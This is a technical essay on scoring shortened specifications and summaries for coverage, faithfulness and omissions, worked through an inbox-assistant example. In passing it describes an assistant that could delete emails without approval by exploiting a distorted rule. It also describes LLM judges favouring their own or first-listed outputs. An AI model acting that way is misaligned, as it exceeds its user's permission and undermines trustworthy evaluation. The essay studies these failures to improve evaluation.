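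f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B).

The algorithm guarantees at least half of the best possible value, less a penalty for length. That may be good enough for shortening a prompt, but it is too loose to serve as a ceiling.

McDonald instead subtracts a penalty for every pair of similar sentences. With this penalty, the exact solution sometimes matched human summaries slightly less well than an approximate one. McDonald attributes this to the penalty treating sentences with different content as repetitions, because such sentences often share names or places. An exact solution is of little use if the measure of overlap is crude. For a specification, merging duplicates when dividing the text into units is usually simpler than penalizing overlap.

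### Wording that saves space

The lengths in a knapsack problem are fixed, but a summariser can shorten items by rewording them. If it cuts R2 from 15 words to 10 without losing anything, then R1, R2, R4 and R5 fit into 50 words and earn 30 points. Dividing 30 by the old ceiling of 26 gives an attainable score of 1.15. A score above 1 shows that the ceiling was too low for a system that can reword.

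One solution is to give each unit the length of its shortest adequate wording. When the shorter wording loses some detail, the evaluator can list both wordings, each with its own length and value, and allow at most one. This is called a multiple-choice knapsack, and the survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it for choosing the passages that a language model will read. If the ten-word version of R2 is worth 4 points instead of 5, the ceiling is 29.

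Shorter wording is risky, however. Zhang and colleagues note that rewriting can alter or omit exact details such as numbers, so their method selects only whole sentences. *The ICSI Summarization System at TAC 2008* (Gillick, Favre and Hakkani-Tür, 2008) describes two summarisers entered in a competition, one of which could use shortened sentences as well as the originals. That system did well on an automatic measure of word overlap, but human judges scored it lower than the simpler one. Giving every shortened wording the full value of the original may therefore set the ceiling too high.

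An evaluator without time to check all the wordings can report a range of scores, using a low ceiling based on the original lengths and a high one based on the shortest wordings, counted at full value. The version with R1, R2 and R3 is a poor selection under either ceiling, scoring 0.73 against 26 and 0.63 against 30.

### The Pyramid method

A ceiling can also depend on the number of units instead of words. The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004 for grading summaries of news, works this way. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes the procedure in detail. Several people summarise the same source, and annotators look for content that recurs across the summaries, in units no longer than a clause. A unit's weight is the number of people who included it. In one example with six summaries, all six mention that an executive named Lopez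 left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that unit has a weight of 6. Only three say it happened in March 1993, so the date has a weight of 3.

The score is then

total weight of the units in the summary ÷ highest total weight possible with the same number of units.

Suppose summaries by four people contain two units with a weight of 4 and four units with a weight of 3. The best summary with four units has a total weight of 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A summary whose units have weights of 4, 3, 3 and 1 has a total weight of 11, so its score is 11/14, or about 0.79.

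This denominator rewards stopping early. A summary with a single unit of weight 4 gets a perfect score, because no other summary with one unit could score higher. The modified score bases the denominator on the average number of units in the human summaries instead. If that average is four, the one-unit summary gets 4/14, or 0.29. Nenkova and colleagues found that the modified score distinguished better between systems in a 2005 competition and agreed more closely with other human ratings. The attainable score resembles the modified score because its maximum depends on the budget, not on how much the system writes.

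Counting units works poorly when their lengths differ a lot. The best four units in the inbox example are worth 30 points, but they take 55 words. Under the original Pyramid score, the best possible 50-word version would get only 26/30, or 0.87.

The weights are a more serious problem for specifications. Nenkova and colleagues assume that the people writing the summaries are equally good at it. If only one of six engineers understands why a rule matters and includes it, the rule gets a weight of 1, the same as a detail that one other engineer included on a whim.

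### The rate-distortion function for summarisers

A knapsack calculation gives the ceiling for a single specification. Information theory can set a limit for a summariser that works on many texts. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, define it as

R_S(D) = min over p(S|T) of (1/L̄) · I(S; T | ℓ(T)), subject to E[d(S, T)] ≤ D.

The symbols have these meanings:

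- T is a random text from some source, such as a newspaper, and S is its summary.
- p(S|T) describes the summariser, by the probability that it produces summary S when the text is T. The minimum is over all possible summarisers.
- d(S, T) is the distortion, a number for how badly the summary represents the text. E[d(S, T)] is its average, and D is the highest average that the user will accept.
- ℓ(T) is the length of the text, and L̄ is the average length.
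- I(S; T | ℓ(T)) is the mutual information between summary and text. It measures how much the summary reduces uncertainty about which text it came from, for someone who already knows the text's length.
- R_S(D) is the resulting rate, a lower limit on the length of the summary as a fraction of the text.

Arda and Yener prove that a summariser with a fixed rate R and an average distortion of at most D must have R ≥ R_S(D). This holds because a summary of a given length can take only so many forms, which limits how much information it can carry about the text.

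Their example has four equally likely texts, 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111, and four possible summaries, 0, 1, 00 and 111. A table gives the distortion for each pair. With one digit, a quarter of the length, the best summariser has an average distortion of 0.75. With two digits the average falls to 0.25, and with three it reaches zero. The theoretical limit for zero distortion is lower than three-quarters of the length. Identifying one of four equally likely texts takes two binary digits, and each text has four, so R_S(0) is 2/4, or 0.5. No summariser can beat this limit, and one that handles a single text at a time may not be able to reach it.

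The theorem holds for any distortion measure, so whoever chooses the measure decides what counts as a loss. Defining d as the share of importance lost matches weighted coverage. With that definition, the inbox version with R1, R2 and R3 has a distortion of 0.49 and the best 50-word version has 0.30.

The best selection can change if every lost unit counts equally. Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, measure distortion by the questions that a summary can no longer answer. They arrange the questions in levels, from general to detailed, and weight those within a level equally. The ideal summary that answers k questions from one level then consists of the k shortest statements. In the inbox example, the shortest selection of four units is R4, R5, R6 and either R2 or R3, at 45 words. It omits R1, the main task, because R1 is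 long.

For real news articles, Arda and Yener measured distortion as the squared distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a text. They needed a shortcut like this because there are far too many possible texts and summaries to compare directly. But the embedding of a 200-page specification may barely change when a ten-word rule disappears. Their estimated limit is also least accurate at low distortion, the range where a shortened specification usually needs to be. The estimate rises to infinity as distortion approaches zero, even though copying the whole text achieves zero distortion.

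The limit D also applies only to average distortion, so a summariser can meet it across a thousand specifications and still ruin one of them. The rate-distortion function is useful for comparing systems over a large collection, but the knapsack ceiling is more informative for a single specification with known weights.

### Peyrard's formula for importance

All of these ceilings require someone to supply the weights or choose the distortion measure. Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, tries to derive importance from what the source contains and what the reader already knows:

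importance of unit i = (1/C) · dᵢ^α / kᵢ^β.

Here dᵢ is the unit's share of the source, and kᵢ is its share of the reader's background knowledge. The exponents α and β set how strongly each counts, and C is the sum of all the ratios, which makes the results add up to 1. Peyrard derives the formula from four requirements. A unit must be more important than another that is equally prominent in the source but more familiar, and more important than one that is equally familiar but less prominent. The contributions of source and background must be additive when expressed as quantities of information, and the importance scores must sum to 1.

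With α and β both set to 1, three units might work out as follows.

| Unit | d | k | d/k | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.52 |

C takes up the least space in the source but gets more than half of the importance, because the reader knows so little about it. The results depend heavily on the exponents. If α is 2, they are 0.37, 0.27 and 0.36, and A ranks highest.

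Peyrard tested the formula on news, using word frequencies for d and setting both exponents to 1. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.294 with human Pyramid scores, compared with 0.225 for the best of the older measures. This means the formula ordered about 65 percent of pairs of summaries the same way the human assessors did, which is far from good enough to replace an author's weights.

Frequency is a reasonable clue to importance in news, where reports repeat the main facts, but a specification may give a vital rule only once. Suppose an agent's working history mentions suggesting deletions 60 times, grouping by sender 39 times and waiting for approval once. If the reader is equally familiar with all three, their importance is 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The approval rule would get half of the total only if its share of the reader's background knowledge were about 0.5 percent, with the rest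 split equally between the other two. But asking before deleting is ordinary caution, so a realistic share would be much higher, and the formula would give the rule very little importance. The DNS experiments showed that cutting what a reader should already know is risky.

Peyrard does allow other readings of the formula, in which d stands for a unit's contribution to the text's meaning or a low k marks something the user cares about. Either reading could save the approval rule from being cut. But the evaluator would then have to know how important the rule is before using the formula, which is supposed to calculate that importance.

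### Ties and near-ties

Even with exact weights, two selections can tie for best. With a 20-word budget, R1 alone earns 10 points, and so do R4 and R6 together. The first selection produces an assistant that suggests deletions but has no instruction to wait, while the second produces one that does nothing. If the user clearly prefers one of them, the weights don't fully capture that preference, and a fixed condition on R1 or R4 would break the tie.

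Other ties are harmless, as in the Pyramid example with two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3, where six different four-unit summaries share the top score. In *Enumeration of Extractive Oracle Summaries*, Hirao, Nishino and colleagues (2017) looked for the sets of source sentences that best matched each human summary of a group of news articles. For more than 80 percent of the human summaries, several sets tied for first place. Grades based on a system's overlap with all of the best sets agreed significantly better with human judgement than grades based on only one. An evaluator who compares a system's selection with a single model answer will mark down other selections that are just as good. Using the attainable score avoids this because the evaluator compares points rather than selections.

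Small errors in the weights can also turn a clear winner into a tie. The evaluator can check for this by changing one weight at a time and solving the problem again. At 50 words, R4 stays in the best inbox version unless its weight falls below 4, and R2 stays out unless its weight rises above 7. R4's weight is 9 and R2's is 5, so neither decision is close. In *Exact scalable sensitivity analysis for the next release problem*, Harman, Krinke and colleagues (2014) developed an exact method for analysing the effect of such changes in software planning. According to Veerapen and colleagues, the method's underlying algorithm can solve a problem with 1,500 independent requirements in 25 seconds.

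## Checking that the kept parts still say what the source said

The attainable score counts a unit at full weight whenever the short version includes it. This assumes that the unit still means what it meant in the source, which is safe if the system copied the unit but risky if the system reworded it. The table gives four of the inbox instructions in full, each with a shorter wording that a careless system might produce.

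| Unit | Full wording | Shortened wording | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Look through the inbox each morning and suggest emails that I could delete, unless they arrived in the past month. | Suggest emails to delete each morning. | Lost "unless" |
| R4 | You must not delete anything until I tell you to. | Deletions should wait for my approval. | "Must" softened to "should" |
| R5 | Never suggest deleting any email that comes from my bank. | Never suggest financial emails. | Scope widened |
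| R7 | I have had this account since 2015, and I think that most of the clutter probably comes from old newsletters. | Most clutter comes from old newsletters. | Guess hardened into fact |

An assistant that follows the shortened wordings may suggest deleting an email that arrived yesterday. It may delete obvious spam without asking, because "should" leaves room for exceptions. It will never suggest deleting advertisements from credit-card companies, and it may treat newsletters the user enjoys as clutter.

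The four shortened wordings total only 22 words. With full credit they would earn 27 points, one more than the best selection of the original wordings earns in 50 words. An evaluator who counts units without checking their meaning would therefore score the distorted wordings above the accurate ones.

### Checking one claim at a time

To check accuracy, an evaluator splits the short version into single claims, finds the passage in the source that bears on each claim, and decides whether the passage entails it. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. For an instruction, the claim is that the source asks for it. The evaluator then averages the results, as one of the methods in *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unsupported statements, does:

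accuracy = supported claims ÷ all claims in the short version.

The 22-word version makes five claims, because R1 contains both a task and a time. The source supports "suggest emails to delete" and "each morning". It also supports "deletions should wait for my approval", since anything that must wait also should wait. It doesn't support the rule about financial emails, because the user mentioned only the bank. It also doesn't support the statement about newsletters, which was a guess. The accuracy is 3/5, or 0.60.

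This check caught only two of the four distortions. The softened "must" passed because entailment allows a claim to be weaker than its source. The lost "unless" passed because the source does contain a request for suggestions, although a stricter evaluator might have read the claim as "suggest any email" and rejected it.

The score also depends on how much text the evaluator checks at a time. Two of the four sentences pass, so scoring by sentence gives 0.50. Many research benchmarks define a summary as faithful only if every sentence is, and under that rule the score is 0. Averages can hide serious errors in summaries of long specifications, because a summary with 200 claims can reverse the most important rule and still score 0.995. The evaluator should report the failed claims alongside the average.

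Finding the right passage is slow, and it took the annotators for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) more time than any other part of the task. An evaluator who can't find the passage may conclude that the system invented the claim, and one who stops at the first match may miss an exception a hundred pages later. The judge in *HalluScan* can also rely on general knowledge, but an evaluator of specifications should forbid this, because even a sensible rule is an addition if the author never wrote it.

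### From trained classifiers to LLM judges

Researchers have automated this check in several ways. Kryściński and colleagues built FactCC (2020) by training a classifier on automatically corrupted sentences, for example ones with swapped names or numbers. QAGS, a method from the same year, generates questions from the summary, answers them from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. For a question about which emails to leave alone, the shortened R5 would give "financial emails" and the original "email from my bank", which shows that the shortened rule is broader. But if the only question were what the assistant should suggest, both versions of R1 would give "emails to delete", and QAGS would miss the dropped "unless".

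AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) uses one model trained on several related tasks, including entailment and question answering. It splits the source into chunks, scores each summary sentence against the chunk that best supports it, and averages the scores. An exception in a different chunk therefore does not affect the result.

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, compared automatic scores for short hotel descriptions with the share of people who saw an error in each. A simple count of shared words correlated with the human judgements almost as well (0.63) as a recent entailment model (0.67), and much better than an older entailment model (0.08). But shared words are a poor guide for specifications. "Delete emails" would get full marks because it uses only words from R1.

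LLM judges now do much of this checking. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, four models from 2024 gave faithfulness scores for English summaries that correlated with human scores at 0.55 to 0.67. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested newer judges on sentences that models had written from structured data. On a five-point scale, Claude Opus 5 gave the same score as the human annotators for 70 percent of 108 held-out examples. The scale also penalised omissions, so it didn't measure accuracy alone.

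A single figure can hide large differences between judges. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested six models on 2,675 texts, some of which contradicted their source or went beyond it. Three of them had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6 percent, which is the average of the share of flawed texts that a judge flags and the share of sound texts that it passes. Their errors were very different:

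| Judge | Flawed texts missed | Sound texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 shortened specifications contain an unsupported claim. At these rates, Perplexity Decider would miss about 16 and wrongly flag 30 sound ones. gpt-6-sol would miss only 3 but wrongly flag 274. If a mistake could delete someone's email and a person is available to review the flagged texts, gpt-6-sol is probably the better choice, although it cost over a hundred times as much in this test.

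### Claims that become broader and firmer

The best-known evidence that shortening a text broadens its claims is *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, put a past finding in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

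Peters and Chin-Yee had models summarize 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained a broad conclusion. When they simply asked for a summary, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised these numbers to 87, 80 and 93, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's number fell from 31 to 24. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by medical experts writing for other experts.

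These models are now old, and a change of tense alone counted, so some of the cases would be harmless in a specification. But newer work finds a similar pattern with uncertainty. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models from 2025 on summarising clinical notes and rewriting them for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and turned about two in five uncertain or negative findings into definite statements.

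Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences. Most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the expressed certainty as to lower it. The effect can build up with repeated paraphrasing. One Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20 percent of medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. An agent that repeatedly compacts its history could end up stating a guess as fact in the same way.

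It isn't clear how best to prevent this. Belem and colleagues found that changing the prompt reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it, and Du and colleagues found the same when they explicitly asked models to preserve uncertainty. The two studies that tested turning off random variation in the output had conflicting results. Doing so reduced broad conclusions in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiments but increased distortion of certainty in Belem and colleagues' experiments.

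None of these experiments tested whether models soften a "must". *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a comparison of human and AI writing, found that AI text uses "must" and "cannot" at least as often as human text does, so it gives no particular reason to expect softening. Evaluators should check for both softening and hardening, since changing a "should" to a "must" could make a team spend weeks on something optional.

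Combining instructions can also change their meaning. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes a bank that expands one business in London and opens another in Frankfurt, and a summary that wrongly places both businesses in both cities. A summariser could make the same kind of mistake by combining R2 and R3 into "send a weekly report grouped by sender". This is shorter, but it no longer requires the daily suggestions to be grouped.

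### When leaving out a detail misleads the reader

Many accuracy checks allow lost details by design. The guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation* do this, and they also allow broader terms in place of specific ones if the original information is preserved. Under these rules, R1 would probably pass without its "unless", and a lenient judge might even accept "financial emails".

The allowance for omissions is needed because every summary omits details. Adeola (2026) shows in *Focus On Facts* what can happen without it. Adeola trained a model to give similar embeddings to texts containing the same facts. Each training example paired a text with a longer rewrite that kept all its facts and a near-copy with one fact changed. Before training, the model rated the rewrite as closer to the original than the near-copy was in only 0.4 percent of test cases. After training, it did so in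 29 percent.

Adeola then tried the model on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that experts had rated for consistency with the source. The correlation between the model's similarity scores and those ratings fell from 0.206 before training to 0.020 after it. A consistent summary needs only to have its facts among those of the source:

facts in summary ⊆ facts in source.

The training rewarded texts for having equal sets of facts. A summary whose every statement matches the source can still fall far short of that standard if it omits most of the article. The penalty for omissions may not explain the whole fall in the correlation, which was weak to begin with, because the trained model also tended to rate most pairs of texts as similar. Even so, near-complete retention is the wrong standard for a 50-word version of a 100-word specification.

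An evaluator needs a rule between these extremes. Schmidtová and colleagues asked annotators to mark information taken out of context as "misleading". But when experts reviewed a sample of marked errors of all types, they found that slightly over half weren't errors. The guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reserve the top informativeness score for summaries that omit nothing "that would change the reader's understanding". That standard is too broad here, because almost any new fact changes someone's understanding a little.

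A narrower test is to ask what a reader would do after reading the short sentence, and then show them the missing words. *If the reader would have to take back part of that plan, the omission is misleading. If the reader would only have something to add, it isn't.*

Someone who reads only "suggest emails to delete each morning" might list an email from yesterday, and would have to remove it after seeing the "unless". If the short version had dropped "each morning" instead, a reader who had already made one list would only need to make more. Omitting the date in R7 is just as harmless. A reader who planned to delete obvious spam because of the softened "must" would have to abandon the plan, so the test also catches that change, which entailment missed.

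A cautious reader might ask about exceptions before making any plan, but others might not. If the reader is an agent, the evaluator can run it on a copy of the mailbox, once with each wording, and check whether it does anything under the shorter wording that the full wording forbids.

R5 is harder to handle because it is an exception to R1. Dropping all of R5 would also lead the assistant to make suggestions it would have to take back. To avoid counting that loss twice, the evaluator should apply the test only to words missing from inside a kept unit, and treat R5 as a missing unit with its own weight. The evaluator will therefore count more omissions and fewer inaccuracies when a specification puts every exception in a separate rule than when it uses long sentences, even if the systems lose exactly the same information.

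If distorted units earned no points, the 22-word version would score 0 instead of 27. That is probably too strict for R1, which still gives the assistant most of its task. The user can set partial values in advance, such as 7 points for R1 without its exception and none for R4 written as a "should".

### Checking the judge against people

LLM judges can respond to things unrelated to accuracy. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), one leading model compared pairs of texts and chose the first one 83 percent of the time, never declaring a tie. Belem and colleagues dealt with this by asking twice, with the order reversed, and counting contradictory answers as a tie. Checking each claim against the source avoids the problem because the judge doesn't choose between two summaries.

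A summary's length and tone can also sway the judge. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small open models pairs of summaries with the same content. Padding one summary with redundant text moved 4 to 11 percent of verdicts in its favour, and a more confident tone had about the same effect. Asking the judges to reason through a list of criteria made them more susceptible to both. Having them quote evidence first and then score using only those quotations cut the shift to 2 percent or less. Larger models may be less easily swayed, but the precaution takes little extra work.

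A judge may also rate its own writing differently. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more favourably than other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own less favourably. It is therefore safer to judge a summary with a different model from the one that wrote it.

Specific questions make it easier to look for distortions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty, such as whether a summary overstates a conclusion by leaving out "may" or "suggests". A checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) covers whether the summary preserves negations, conditions, qualifiers and exceptions. But small changes to a checklist can have large effects. In the same study, one round of revision reduced the share of consistent summaries that passed from 78.4 to 54.9 percent, so the evaluator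 should retest the judge after every change.

That test needs examples that weren't used to write the judge's prompt. Kochelka and colleagues refined their prompt using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview and 540 human-rated examples. DeepSeek's agreement with people on those examples was 0.555, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. On 108 new examples it fell to 0.350, while another judge, Kimi K3, stayed at 0.71. DeepSeek's scores also made models look three to four times as sensitive to false input data as Kimi's did.

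Human labels need checking too. Only 24 percent of Schmidtová and colleagues' paid annotators passed the attention checks. Seeing a model's verdict can influence people. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation* reports that in an earlier benchmark where annotators saw one, 95 percent of their wrong labels matched it. People asked for one label for a whole summary also tend to forgive isolated errors. *Averaging Bias* found that, in one collection, 40 percent of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five LLM judges flagged. An annotator reviewed 28 of those sentences and confirmed that 22 were unfaithful.

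The human reviewers should know the specification, label one claim at a time without seeing the judge's answer, and quote the passage behind each decision. The evaluator can also plant errors in accurate short versions by removing an "unless", softening a "must", widening a scope or stating a guess as fact. Counting how many of each type the judge catches is useful because a judge can agree with people on most claims and still miss every softened "must".

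## Finding what was left out

To find omissions, the evaluator has to go through the source and check whether the short version still contains each requirement. Checking the short version's claims for accuracy can't reveal an omission, because an omission leaves no claim to check. Working from the source takes longer because it is the longer text. It also takes more judgement, because the evaluator has to decide which omissions are faults, and most of what a good short version leaves out should be left out.

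### Language models and missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice gaps under very easy conditions. It gave each model a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. In one sequence, the original began 117, 121, 125 and the copy omitted 121. The remaining lines were unchanged, so a simple program for comparing files could have solved every case.

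The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2 percent. F1 falls both when a model misses a line and when it lists one that the copy still contains. No model scored above 40 percent on code changes. The same kind of test was much easier when Fu and colleagues added lines instead of removing them. Three models scored about 99.5 percent when finding text from the Harry Potter books in poems, and at least 86 percent when finding it in code.

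Fu and colleagues think the cause may be attention, the mechanism that lets a model look back at particular positions in a text as it writes. Unlike an added line, a deleted line has no position to look at. When they put a marker reading "missing line" in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3 percent and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. This supports the explanation but doesn't help an evaluator, who would need to know where the gaps were to mark them.

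The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone checking a nearly complete short version for one lost rule. The models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do far better. But even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can find what a shortened specification left out, because a summary can reword every line of its source and still contain every requirement. When a system shortens by copying whole sentences, the evaluator should use a file-comparison program instead of a model.

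### A test with known omissions

A more realistic test needs short texts that paraphrase the original, and the tester must know exactly what each one leaves out. Fox and colleagues built such a test from medical consultations. A judge compares a doctor's note with the consultation's transcript.

Two public collections already paired transcripts with notes by clinicians, but those notes would have made an unreliable answer key. Fox and colleagues had a model audit 98 of them, and every one differed from its transcript in a way that could affect how someone understood or managed the patient's case. The notes averaged 10.7 such differences in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind. With these notes as the key, a judge that correctly reported a missing allergy would have lost marks whenever the clinician had left it out too. (The Pyramid method has a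 similar weakness, since it gives no weight to content that every human summariser omitted.) The audit was strict, and the notes in one collection were brief by design, so the figures don't mean that the clinicians did poor work.

Fox and colleagues built the answer key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and other model calls audited the list. In 27 consultations for which people had written their own lists, this procedure recovered 646 of 650 facts. A model then used the list to repair the clinician's note and produce a clean version. For most of the omission pairs, they then found every place where the clean note stated a given fact and deleted the fact from some or all of those places. Two models from different families checked that the right text was gone and that the note still read naturally.

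Deleting a fact completely was surprisingly hard. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed the check, usually because some trace of the fact remained or because the edited note read oddly. Nearly a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. The finished test has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy with one planted change. In 298 pairs the copy is missing a fact, and in the other 202 it has an added or altered fact.

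The eight judge designs combine three choices. A judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. It gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. And it answered either once or eight times, with the answers combined. The main measure was

discrimination = (pairs where the flawed note scores lower + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs.

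The eight designs scored between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions and between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content. Guessing would score 0.5. Four of the designs had no instruction to look for omissions, so their low scores are unsurprising, but the four with one still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

Even these figures overstate how well a judge would do in practice, where it sees one note and has no clean copy to compare it with. The design that best distinguished flawed notes from clean ones flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Two others flagged over 40 percent of the flawed notes, but also about 32 percent of the clean ones.

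Fox and colleagues reworded the instructions and also had an automatic optimiser rewrite them, but neither approach produced a usable detector at the same settings. To keep costs low, those settings had the judges answer without reasoning first. Letting one design reason at length raised its discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the pairs, but it also got better at spotting added content, so the gap between the two remained. A Gemini judge showed the same gap, but one of its two designs found about 20 percent of the flawed notes with few false alarms, so the choice of model matters.

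People may not be worse at catching omissions than errors. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the errors.

### Listing the facts first

A judge asked "is anything missing?" has nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues replaced that question with many small ones. A model first lists the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then checks whether the note contains each one. On the same subset of pairs, this raised discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.79. When they gave a judge a list of this kind but asked for a single overall score, it reached 0.63. The list therefore accounted for 0.06 of the 0.22 improvement, and requiring a verdict on every fact accounted for the rest.

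Fox and colleagues tested two versions of the method. The pipeline uses separate model calls to list the facts, audit them, grade their importance and check them against the note. It flags a note if any critical fact is missing. The single prompt does the listing and checking in one call and gives a score, with anything below 10 counting as a flag. The automatic optimiser produced this prompt, which also starts by listing facts, but it was of little use until they reran it with room for the model to reason.

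| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes have an omission like those in the test. The pipeline would flag about 49 of them and 22 clean notes. The single prompt would flag about 74 of them and 50 clean notes. The pipeline's flags are right more often, and they take less time to check because the reviewer knows which fact to look for. But the pipeline would miss about 151 of the flawed notes and the single prompt about 126, so a note that passes either check may still be incomplete.

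Both versions almost never detect that the main statement of a fact is missing when the note repeats the fact elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. Whether they should have flagged more is debatable. The information is still in the note, but in 55 of the 61 such notes in the full collection, it was under a different heading, where someone reading only the relevant section would miss it.

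The thresholds also don't carry over to new material. On 261 notes from commercial products, the single prompt flagged 85.1 percent of notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2 percent of notes in which reviewers had confirmed no problem. The pipeline flagged 51.7 and 22.4 percent, respectively. It marked about twice as many facts as missing from each real note as from each flawed note in the test (2.0 against 1.1), so an evaluator has to set the threshold on examples of the texts to be judged.

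Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, and their pipeline resembles the procedure used to build the test, which could have given it an advantage. A cruder list-and-check method with different prompts reached a discrimination of 0.80 on the same pairs, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on that resemblance. But when Fox and colleagues scored notes by the share of listed facts each contained, discrimination on added or altered content fell to 0.66, because inventing something doesn't lower that share. An evaluator who uses this method still needs a separate accuracy check.

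### Checking the inbox instructions

The seven requirement units of the inbox example are already a list of this kind. Suppose a system produces the following 50-word version, which consists of R1, R2 and R3:

> Look through the inbox each morning and suggest emails more than a month old that I could delete. Group the suggestions by sender so I can go through each sender's emails together. Send me a report every Friday listing the deletions I approved that week.

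The evaluator turns each unit into a yes-or-no question without looking at the short version, then answers the questions from the short version alone.

| Unit | Weight | Does the short version … | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 10 | ask for suggestions of emails to delete? | Yes |
| R2 | 5 | ask for grouping by sender? | Yes |
| R3 | 4 | ask for a weekly report? | Yes |
| R4 | 9 | forbid deleting anything until the user says so? | No |
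| R5 | 6 | rule out suggesting the bank's emails? | No |
| R6 | 1 | ask for bullet points? | No |
| R7 | 2 | explain where most of the clutter comes from? | No |

R4 is the difficult one. The sentence containing "the deletions I approved" only covers what goes in a report, but the phrase suggests that the user approves deletions, so a hurried judge could count the rule as present. An assistant could delete 200 emails on its own, list the three that the user had approved, and still comply. Asking the judge to quote the words that impose the rule should catch this, because there aren't any. Fragments like this do lead to missed omissions. Fox and colleagues' single prompt flagged 53 percent of notes when no trace of the fact remained, but only 28 percent when a fragment did.

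Three of the four missing units are faults. The fourth, R7, is also left out of the best 50-word version, so no reasonable system would have kept it. R4, R5 and R6 need 30 words in total, exactly the space that R2 and R3 take up, and are worth 16 points, compared with 9 for R2 and R3. The evaluator can report these three as avoidable omissions, starting with R4.

### Changing the source to see whether the summary depends on it

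An evaluator can also look for an omission by changing a fact in the source and checking whether the summary becomes a less likely summary of it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) develops this method for facts the evaluator has already picked out. In one of its examples, the source says nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. If the source said two thirds instead, a summary containing "nearly three quarters" would no longer fit it, while one containing "a large share" would fit about as well as before.

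A language model can measure the fit, because it assigns a probability to each token of a text given what came before. For a summary S with T tokens s₁, …, s_T and a source X, the fit is the average log probability:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) · [log p(s₁ | X) + log p(s₂ | X, s₁) + … + log p(s_T | X, s₁, …, s_T₋₁)].

If X′ is the source with the fact changed, then

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′).

A large Δ suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a Δ near zero suggests that it doesn't. The model only scores the existing summary. Where possible, the method averages the results over several replacements, such as two thirds, one half and one third.

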